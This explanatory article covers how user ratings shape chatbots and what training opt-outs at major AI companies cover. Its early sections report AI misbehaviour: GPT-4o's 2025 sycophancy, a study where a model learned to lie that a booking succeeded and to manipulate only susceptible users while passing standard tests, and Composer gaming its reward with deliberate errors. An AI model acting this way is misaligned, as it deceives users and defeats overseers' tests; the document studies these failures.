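| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But visitors to Chatbot Arena, who resemble ordinary users more than paid annotators do, strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. This fits the suspicion that people favour agreement when they rate answers to their own questions. However, the HH-RLHF crowdworkers also judged replies as if they had written the requests, and their preference for agreement was much smaller.

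*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophancy made people trust the models more, so a developer that removes it may lose some of its users' approval.

Besides ratings, information about the user can also increase inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, such agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Memory features can supply similar information, so a chatbot may flatter a regular user more than a new one even if its weights haven't changed.

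### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its more detailed account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

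OpenAI already trained its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. It believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't publish the weight of each signal, so this example uses invented numbers to show how that could happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. If thumbs count for 10% of the total, flattery lowers the reward by 0.13. If they count for 40%, it raises the reward by 0.08, and training begins to favour it.

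The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and the rest kept the old one. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. Such tests count thumbs-ups, preferences between replies and usage, so they measure much the same approval that the new training signal rewarded, and a flattering model should do well on them.

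Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because results with users were good, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

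OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates. It kept training on ratings but said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The two reports make it likely that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but they don't show how much. OpenAI described its account as an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. To isolate the effect of the ratings, the company would have to train the same update with and without them and compare the results. It has not reported such a test.

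### Manipulating only some users

An experiment published the year before had produced much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to write more replies like those that had earned a thumbs-up and fewer like those that had earned a thumbs-down, then had the retrained model talk to more simulated users.

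In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a faulty tool. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool's output, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described an urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to give that encouragement.

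Not everyone would reward harmful advice, so in a further experiment Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users in the therapy-style chats susceptible, while the rest approved of sensible replies. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

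The team tried two remedies:

- **More safety training:** They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style chats fell only a little, while the model's scores on standard safety tests improved.
- **Filtering:** They had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip.

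Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the manipulative models. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights also became more harmful, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but it didn't measure how often commercial chatbots develop the same behavior. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and no real people took part. Commercial developers also select and review chats before training on them, and combine ratings with other rewards. The 2% result is still worrying because the behavior emerged when only a small minority of users rewarded bad advice.

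Companies later reported milder problems in products with real users. Nie and colleagues released eight versions of Meta's character chatbot to the public between mid-2024 and April 2025, and seven of them increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12, which lowered active users' engagement with the characters by 2.9%. It had learned to score well on the reward model more than to satisfy the people whose preferences that model was supposed to represent. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' chats, but in only 43.7% of those based on internal testers' chats.

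Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning. The team also found that data on users' reactions was noisy, so it based its main reward on the preferences of trained annotators. It used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue chatting only to choose training examples. These precautions protect engagement, but flattery can also raise it, so the engagement gains don't show that users were better off.

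### Hours, days or months

Microsoft's Tay shows how quickly users can affect a chatbot's output. The company released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was repeating offensive remarks and then producing its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that the company's head of research had apologised by 25 March. A chatbot can repeat a user's words without any training, so Tay's tweets alone don't show how much of the change came from learning.

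The fastest documented retraining today is in programming tools. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and programmers accepted or rejected each suggestion. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next one took one and a half to two hours.

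The reward can teach the model when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does better to suggest an edit only when the chance is above 25%. The version trained this way, with a more complicated reward, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

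The same company retrained Composer, a model for longer programming tasks, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in an A/B test, 2.28% more of Composer's edits stayed in programmers' code and 3.13% fewer users sent dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also learned to game its reward. The company had been discarding examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making such errors on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The company noticed both problems and changed the reward.

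Chatbots usually change more slowly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and Meta updated its character chatbot about once a month. A programmer often shows within an hour whether an edit was useful, by keeping or deleting it, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice to leave a job may not know for months whether the advice was good. Retraining faster on that person's immediate approval would mostly repeat the same mistake sooner.

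### Learning from chats nobody rated

Most users never press a rating button, but their next message may show whether the chatbot's reply was good. Several teams have used the WildChat collection to test whether models can learn from these messages.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had a model assess each reply twice, once as if it were writing it for the first time and once with the user's next message as a hint. For each token in the reply, they calculated

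A = log(probability with the hint / probability without it)

Training makes tokens with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. In one example, a user asked for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and complained when the chatbot added an explanation after "YES". If the complaint lowered the probability of the first token after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05, that token's A would be −2.3, and training would make the explanation less probable.

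The team trained four open models on 14,000 conversations. The second column shows how often a language model judged the four models' answers better than a reference model's, and the third shows how often the four models followed precise instructions.

| Model | Answers preferred, before and after | Instructions followed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9% → 46.1% | 81.9% → 83.2% |
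| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% → 51.9% | 83.9% → 85.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after example answers | 34.3% → 35.2% | 80.2% → 80.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 50.4% → 51.8% | 80.2% → 80.4% |

Most of the gains are small, and Qwen3-4B, which improved the most, got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. But nobody had to rate anything, and the conversations were with older OpenAI models rather than the models being trained. The method could also teach a model to give in, since it treats a user's objection to a correct answer as a hint too.

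Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used follow-up messages to make preference pairs. They found that in 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, the user tried again and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its reply using that feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In a study with ten participants, people preferred the trained model's answers 72.6% of the time.

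Much of the benefit depended on discarding bad examples. The model's score in a simulation of users' preferences rose by 23.4 percentage points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out errors in mathematical solutions without correcting them. Training on these exchanges raised the model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

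Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat replies, labelling each according to how the user reacted. The model performed about as well overall as reward models trained on people's explicit choices. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from users, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive.

Some of the negative messages came from users who were annoyed that the chatbot had rightly refused a request. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 of these labels, or 0.3% of the total. With the corrections, their smaller reward model chose a proper refusal over a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5% without them. However, the corrections also made the model less likely to choose a helpful answer to a harmless request (72.0%, down from 97.0%).

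A few users can therefore bias feedback, especially on subjects that get little other feedback. The annoyed users in WildChat presumably had no plan to change a model, but a coordinated group could try to. A developer can limit how much any one person contributes and check for unusual patterns in the ratings. Collecting feedback from more people also helps. Jin et al. and Peng et al. both got better models with data from many users than with the same amount from a few.

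### When a model's output becomes training data

Users also affect later models when they publish a chatbot's text. If the tenant posts her letter on a housing forum, another company may train a model on it.

Some researchers worry that models trained on other models' output will lose variety with each generation, a process called model collapse. The simplest example uses a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, instead of a language model. Draw n random numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The standard fit measures the spread of the numbers around their own average, which is always at least as close to them as the true average is. It therefore underestimates the variance, a measure of spread, and on average each round multiplies it by

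(n − 1) / n

With n = 100, that is 0.99. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

Statisticians can correct this error by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, but the correction doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. The random errors multiply from round to round, so a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. If the variance rises by 50% in one round and falls by 50% in the next, only 75% of the original is left.

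A similar example in *ForTIFAI* (2025) shows that values far from the average disappear first. For a language model, the equivalent would be rare words, minority dialects and facts that few pages mention.

In this example, each round throws away all the earlier numbers. If instead the original 100 are kept and each round adds 100 new ones, with the next curve fitted to them all, round k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nk²), which quickly approaches 1. After 100 rounds, about 98% of the variance remains, and further rounds hardly reduce it.

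*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The error grew steadily when new data replaced the old in each round, but stayed below a fixed limit when the data accumulated. Replacing the data doesn't always cause collapse, but avoiding collapse takes more and more generated text. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a normal curve keeps some of its variance only if the number of new samples grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

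Real training is closer to the case in which data accumulate. Common Crawl still has pages from before chatbots existed, and people continue to write new ones. Developers can't always tell human text from generated text, but *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds that a normal curve fitted to an unlabelled mixture of real and generated data can avoid collapse under certain conditions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. These results are about simple models, so they don't guarantee that a language model will keep every dialect or obscure fact.

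People tend to post the chatbot replies they like, which favours some kinds of text before any developer trains on it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates an extreme version of this selection, in which only the highest-scoring 5% of generated samples go into the next round. Generating more samples did not prevent the loss of variety, though keeping the earlier data slowed it markedly. If people prefer to share flattering replies, their taste could influence even models whose developers never collected ratings.

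## What does a training opt-out guarantee?

A training opt-out stops a company from training its main models on most of a user's future chats. The company can still store those chats, let staff read some of them and use them to personalise its answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also make exceptions to the opt-out, and a user can trigger one by rating a reply. Users can check that the training setting is off, but nobody outside the company can verify what it does with the chats.

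### Six companies' policies

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines what six chatbot makers' policies allowed them to do with users' chats as of May 2025. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. By some estimates, they had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The Stanford researchers started with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They then opened new accounts and collected the policies they found through the sign-up screens, chat windows and settings. This gave them 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI.

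The team sorted passages into categories such as training, retention and human review. They took most of the categories from California's main privacy law and added others for practices specific to AI. They sorted the passages by hand rather than with language models, which might have invented things, and a second researcher reviewed each person's work.

King and colleagues found that all six companies appeared to train on chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training. The team relied instead on Amazon's notice to users of its Nova chatbot that it might keep and review their chats to improve its services, including AI models. Other companies often wrote only that they "may" use chats. The team assumes that a company does what it reserves the right to do, unless it says otherwise. That is sensible for someone deciding what to type,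 but it doesn't show how many chats any company uses.

Four of the six companies also appeared to train on teenagers' chats. Google did so only if the teenager opted in. The researchers inferred this for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because those companies' policies had no separate rule for older children. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, though it didn't verify their age. OpenAI now lets a parent manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account.

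The paper is less reliable on some details. It states in the text that Google offers no clear way to opt out, but lists one in its summary table. Google's current pages support the table.

### The settings in 2026

The table below covers personal plans. The entries for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon come from a study by King and colleagues, and those companies may have changed their terms since it was done. The study did not include xAI, which makes Grok.

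| Company and date | Trains by default? | Control | Exceptions when training is off | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Yes | "Improve the model for everyone" switch, or a request in the privacy portal | Conversations with a rated reply; Daybreak sessions; separate switches for voice and Codex environments | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
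| Google, August 2026 | Yes | "Keep Activity" switch | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats; anonymised data | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the switch off; up to three years after human review |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The user has to choose | Model training setting | Chats flagged for safety review; feedback | Up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion; flagged chats up to two years |
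| Microsoft, May 2025 | Yes | Opt-out available | Not stated | Not indefinitely |
| Meta, May 2025 | Yes | No clear control | Not applicable | As long as Meta needs them |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Apparently | None stated | Not applicable | Indefinitely |

Anthropic is hard to classify as opt-in or opt-out. It used to train only on chats from users who had opted in, apart from flagged chats and feedback. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it announced that everyone on a personal plan would have to choose whether to allow training on their chats. New users would choose at sign-up, and existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. King and colleagues count this as training by default. The privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, also says that Anthropic may train on chats "unless you opt out", whereas Anthropic's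 help pages describe users who "choose to allow" it. Users who don't remember their choice can find out only by checking the setting.

### Past chats and separate switches

Suppose an OpenAI user, a Google user and an Anthropic user all allow training from January to November and switch it off on 1 December. OpenAI promises only to leave new conversations out of training, so it can still train on the earlier ones. Google's promise also covers only future chats, and the earlier ones stay in the user's activity until the user or the auto-delete timer removes them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that Anthropic won't use the earlier chats for future training either, although training runs already in progress will still include them.

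Deletion also works differently. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. A de-identified copy may therefore remain after the user deletes the chat. Anthropic says it will not use a deleted chat to train future models. It also says the chats in its training systems are de-identified, so it must either have some way to match a deleted chat with its training copy or wait before making that copy. The company doesn't explain how this works.

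Anthropic's 30-day retention period is how long it may take to erase a chat after the user deletes it. A chat that nobody deletes can stay in the user's history for longer. The five-year period applies to de-identified copies of chats that the user started or resumed after allowing training. If the tenant allowed training today and then added a question to a two-year-old chat about her divorce, that chat would become eligible too.

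One switch doesn't always cover every product. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, voice mode and Codex, the company's coding tool, each have their own training control. The Codex setting, "Include environments", determines whether OpenAI can train on extra context from the environments Codex works in. Neither the ChatGPT switch nor the privacy portal changes this setting, so a programmer who has opted out in ChatGPT could still be sharing that context.

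Google's separate audio setting is more protective. Google doesn't use audio, video or shared screens from Gemini Live, its voice and video mode, to improve its services unless the user turns this setting on. Turning it on also lets Google use recordings that are already in the user's activity. Transcripts of the same conversations fall under Keep Activity, so Google can train on them by default.

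Opting out of training also limits Gemini more than ChatGPT. With Google's Keep Activity setting off, new chats don't appear in the user's activity, and Gemini can't use connected apps such as Google Workspace. ChatGPT users can switch off training and keep their history. Some Gemini users presumably leave training on so they can find their old chats.

Moving chats between services can undo an opt-out. Google lets people import chats from other chatbots and treats those chats like any other Gemini activity, including for training. Someone who had opted out at OpenAI for years could give Google their whole chat history in one upload.

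### Exceptions that override the choice

Feedback is the easiest exception to trigger. If a user who has opted out rates one reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Suppose the tenant has opted out and uses one long conversation for everything. In March she describes her son's asthma, and in June she asks for a soup recipe and gives the reply a thumbs-up. OpenAI may then train on the messages about her son as well as the recipe. If she had asked for the recipe in a new chat, her rating would have applied only to that chat.

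Google limits this exception to the last 24 hours of chats, which it collects along with the feedback. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years. The companies need some context, because a thumbs-down means little without the reply it refers to. But they could ask for permission to use the whole conversation, or collect only the rated reply and the question before it.

A less visible exception covers chats flagged for safety review. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may use these chats to detect violations of its usage policy, including by training models for its Safeguards team. The privacy policy is broader, saying that even after an opt-out, Anthropic will use flagged chats for "model improvement" when this helps it detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". The exception predates the 2025 change, as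 an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, from when ordinary training was opt-in, already had one for flagged chats.

An automated system flags chats, and it makes mistakes. Anthropic said in 2025 that users' data would make its systems less likely to flag harmless chats, which implies that they sometimes flag them. If the system wrongly flagged one harmless chat in 1,000, a hypothetical rate, someone with 2,000 harmless chats would have about an 86% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999^2000). Anthropic may keep flagged chats for two years and the scores from its safety systems for seven. It doesn't say whether it tells users when it flags their chats.

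OpenAI has a similar exception for some specialised users. Its Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, support more sensitive work, and OpenAI may train on what people type in Daybreak sessions even when their switch is off. The company says this helps strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. The switch still applies to everything else those people do in ChatGPT.

Google's settings don't stop the company from turning chats into anonymised data and using that to improve its services. This would matter little if Google only counted how many people asked about rent each month, but if it kept reworded versions of individual chats, an unusual story could still identify someone. Google doesn't say on its Gemini privacy pages which kinds of anonymised data it makes.

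### Training, storage, reading and personalisation

Suppose the tenant switches off training in ChatGPT. A month later she asks which paint to buy, and ChatGPT recommends one suited to a child with asthma. It probably used a saved memory, which has its own setting, so the recommendation isn't evidence that the opt-out failed. To prevent this, she would have to switch off the memory feature or delete that memory.

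People who opt out may hope that the company won't train on their chats, store them, let anyone read them, or use them for personalisation and advertising. The opt-out mainly covers training, and "training" can mean less than people expect. Google says that when Keep Activity is off, it won't train its AI models on new chats but will still use them to protect people. On the same page, it gives updating safety classifiers as an example of protection, so the promise not to train may not cover those classifiers.

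Storage continues in every case. ChatGPT keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, and archiving a chat doesn't affect how long it is kept or whether OpenAI can train on it. Deleting a chat doesn't delete an uploaded file that ChatGPT has saved separately in the user's Library, so the tenant's photo of the mould could outlast the conversation about it. A court can also overrule a deletion, as a US court did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, in a lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*. OpenAI said that the order didn't change users' choices about training, so a company could be required to store a chat that it had promised not to train on.

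When Keep Activity is off, Google still stores each chat for 72 hours. Gemini uses the last 24 hours of the chat to answer follow-up questions. Google also keeps the chats in case of a system failure and uses them for safety checks.

An opt-out also removes only some of the reasons for staff to read chats. OpenAI lists four: investigating abuse or security incidents, helping users or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving models. Opting out removes the last one. OpenAI says it lets only authorised people look at chats and logs their access. At Google, human reviewers may still read chats for safety after an opt-out. Anthropic says it separates chats from the user's ID before any review for model training. Its article *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds that only a small number of people involved in training have access.

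Separating a chat from an account doesn't always hide who wrote it. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the journalists identified at least one person from chats they were shown.

Companies' promises about advertising are also limited. OpenAI says it doesn't sell users' data or share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. This doesn't rule out personalised ads, because a company can use a conversation to choose an ad without showing the conversation to the advertiser. Where ChatGPT carries ads, OpenAI provides separate controls for personalising them. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if this changes. But if someone uses Gemini to add a product to a Google shopping cart, Google may use the cart data for ads, depending on the user's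 settings.

Personalisation can also use sensitive details. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from earlier chats when its memory feature is on. King and colleagues found that Microsoft's Copilot by default remembered details such as a user's name, interests and goals.

### What a temporary chat does

Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history and aren't used for training, whatever the account's training setting. But OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

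Before sending the first message, the user chooses whether a temporary chat is personalised, and can't change this later. A personalised temporary chat can use existing memories, but neither kind creates new ones. So if the tenant wants advice that doesn't take her son's illness into account, she needs an unpersonalised chat.

Saving a temporary chat turns it into an ordinary one, which follows the account's settings for memory and training. If she writes her letter in a temporary chat and saves the chat to find it later, OpenAI may train on it unless she has opted out. Copying the letter into a document on her own computer would avoid this.

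The limits on temporary chats also don't apply to other companies. Some GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT, can send data to outside services. Such a service may keep the data for longer than 30 days and use it for other purposes under its own privacy policy.

Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them, but human reviewers may still read them for safety. Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user has allowed training. The name "incognito" may suggest more privacy than the feature provides, since Anthropic still receives and processes every message.

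### Did ChatGPT's switch turn itself back on?

On 9 and 10 September 2026, users of the technology forum Hacker News reported that ChatGPT's training setting had come back on after they had turned it off. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, a small website critical of AI, describes the discussion. The person who started it had noted when they turned the setting off and later found it on. Another user had turned it off the week before and found it on again that morning. A third noticed the change after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, especially in the EU, said their setting had stayed off for months or years.

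OpenAI was also answering a different complaint at the time, from the developer Edoardo Contente. He had argued that having one opt-out in the app and another in the privacy portal made it seem that using only one might not be enough. OpenAI's Thomas Sottiaux called this "flatly false" and said that the company respects the choice wherever the user makes it. OpenAI's documentation supports him on that point, but he didn't address in his reply whether a switch can turn itself back on. An OpenAI employee in the Hacker News discussion wrote that the company takes great care over privacy, but didn't explain the reports.

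One possible explanation is that an app update or a change of plan might reset the setting. A change of plan would fit the user who had just resubscribed. Moving from a phone to a laptop shouldn't matter, because OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync* says that the setting belongs to the account, not the device. But when someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, OpenAI saves the choice only in that browser, so a person who opted out while signed out and later opened another browser would presumably find the switch on. Someone with two accounts could also mistake one for the other.

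Users can be wrong about settings too. In *Training Opt-Out Setting Has Disappered*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber reported that a redesign had removed the switch, then added an update saying that it was still there. The mistake shows why one person's account isn't enough evidence, though it doesn't explain the later reports, especially the one from the person who had kept a note.

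The number of reports is also weak evidence of the cause. King and colleagues cite a figure of 700 million ChatGPT users in August 2025. If only one in 10,000 of them encountered a real fault, or misremembered what they had done, 70,000 people would believe they had a complaint, which is easily enough to fill a forum thread. The AI Downside found no evidence that OpenAI was changing the switches deliberately, and the reports don't establish that it was.

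A small study could test whether a fault ever turns the training setting back on. Volunteers in several countries would switch training off, take dated screenshots, and check again after every app update and change of plan. If an update reset the switch for 1% of accounts, 300 volunteers would have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If OpenAI keeps a record of changes to the setting, it could find out more quickly by counting the accounts on which the switch went from off to on without any action by the user.

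An unnoticed reset would matter more at OpenAI than at Anthropic. If training were back on for three months before a user switched it off again, OpenAI could still train on the ChatGPT conversations from those months, whereas Anthropic would leave such chats out of future training. Careful users can also send a request through OpenAI's privacy portal. OpenAI says either the switch or the request is enough, but doing both might help if the fault is in the app. For sensitive subjects, they can use temporary chats, which OpenAI doesn't train on whatever the setting.

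### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare old and new copies of a company's terms. For example, one saved copy of OpenAI's page on how it uses data has passages on teenagers' accounts and support conversations, while another lacks them but has a note about legal developments affecting retention. OpenAI's help pages give the last update only in forms such as "3 days ago" and don't list what changed, so outsiders need saved copies to notice changes.

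Technically skilled users can also inspect what a website stores in their browser, but they may misinterpret it. In *Bug fix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user raised concerns about a ChatGPT cookie containing a value called "isOptedOut". Another user read the code that refers to it and replied that it seemed to control whether the cookie stores details such as the person's name and email address, so it wasn't evidence of consent to training. Even a value that recorded the training choice would show only what the user asked for, because OpenAI selects its training data on its own computers.

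In a more ambitious test, a tester could plant a unique phrase in chats and look for it in a later model. Six words picked at random from a list of 7,776 allow about 2 × 10^23 combinations, so a model would be extremely unlikely to produce the phrase by luck. The tester would type the phrase into several chats with training off, wait for a new model, and ask that model to complete the phrase from the first few words. If the model did so with search and memory off, and the phrase had never appeared anywhere else, the opt-out would almost certainly have failed.

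If the model couldn't complete the phrase, the tester would learn very little. The company may not have selected those chats for training, or its privacy filter may have removed the phrase as a possible password. The *Hubble* experiment also suggests that a model may not memorise a phrase that appears only a few times in its training data. The tester should plant a second set of phrases in accounts that allow training. If the model couldn't complete those either, the test wasn't sensitive enough to show whether the company respects opt-outs.

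An auditor inside the company could do much better by picking 1,000 accounts with training switched off and following their chats through the software that selects training data. The check would have to start before de-identification, because afterwards the company may no longer know which account a chat came from. OpenAI had this problem with the 53 images that its agents posted online, which it couldn't link to accounts. It said that none came from users who had opted out, presumably based on the rules for what could enter the dataset. An auditor would need to test whether the software had followed those rules.

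## Does paying keep your data out of training?

Paying for a chatbot doesn't by itself keep conversations out of training, because the companies' rules depend on the type of contract. ChatGPT's paid personal plans, Plus and Pro, share conversations for training by default, as the free plan does, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Anthropic puts Claude Free, Pro and Max under the same consumer terms. Both companies normally don't train on data from business plans or developer interfaces (APIs). OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu among the excluded products, along with versions for healthcare and teachers.

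A free account can have better terms than a paid one. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, trains by default on what people do with the Pro plan of its coding assistant, Copilot. But it exempts students and teachers who get the same plan free, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

### One contract in four accounts

Suppose a buyer at a furniture company wants an OpenAI model to find the risky clauses in a confidential supply contract. She could paste the contract into any of four places.

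| Where she pastes it | Can OpenAI train on it? | How long OpenAI stores it | Who may read it | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | Yes, by default | Until she deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Authorised OpenAI staff and contractors, including to improve models | She opts out or uses a temporary chat |
| ChatGPT Plus or Pro | Yes, by default | The same | The same | The same |
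| Company workspace (ChatGPT Business or Enterprise) | Not by default | Until someone deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more | Possibly her employer's administrators; presumably OpenAI staff in abuse or legal cases | Her employer agrees to share data, or she shares the chat with colleagues |
| API | Not by default | Usually up to 30 days, but longer with some features | Whoever runs the software she used; presumably OpenAI staff in abuse or legal cases | The account's owner agrees to share data, or has a zero-retention arrangement |

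An employee using a company workspace has to think about her employer as well as OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, colleagues don't automatically see each other's chats, and usage reports don't let administrators read them. But ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that in May OpenAI changed its enterprise privacy terms to allow workspace administrators to view, export and delete users' conversations, which previously only the users could view. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* (2026) shows that OpenAI reworded the passage on administrators again in July. An employee would be wise to assume that her employer can read her chats.

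How long OpenAI stores API data depends on which feature the software uses. OpenAI keeps logs of most requests for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law or a safety problem requires it. One of the API's two main chat interfaces also stores each exchange for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off. If the software uploads the contract as a file instead of pasting the text, OpenAI keeps the file until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date set by the developer.

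### Free API access

Developers who use an API without paying may get much weaker data protection than those who pay. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google uses prompts and responses from the unpaid tier to improve its products and machine-learning technologies. Human reviewers may read them, as with personal Gemini chats, and Google tells developers not to submit anything confidential. On the paid tier, Google doesn't use prompts or responses to improve its products, but it logs them for a limited time to detect misuse and meet legal duties.

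Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, counts as a paid service even when it costs nothing, as long as the user's account has access to a project with active billing. An API request counts as paid only if it goes through such a project. A developer with two projects, only one of which has active billing, could therefore send the furniture contract under either set of terms, depending on which access key the software used. Google applies the paid tier's data terms to everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

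OpenAI offers some API customers free use in exchange for their data, which it may use to evaluate and train future models. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes a free allowance of up to 1 million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. If reading the contract and writing a reply took 20,000 tokens, a company could do this up to 50 times a day on a larger model for free.

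### Exceptions to the business promise

Only an organisation's owner can accept that offer, so an employee may not know that the company's traffic goes to OpenAI for training. OpenAI requires the organisation to have permission to share the data and asks it to leave out anything confidential. The owner can limit sharing to selected projects. Opting in also exposes data to risks other than training. The 53 images that OpenAI's agents posted online in 2026 all came from material eligible for training.

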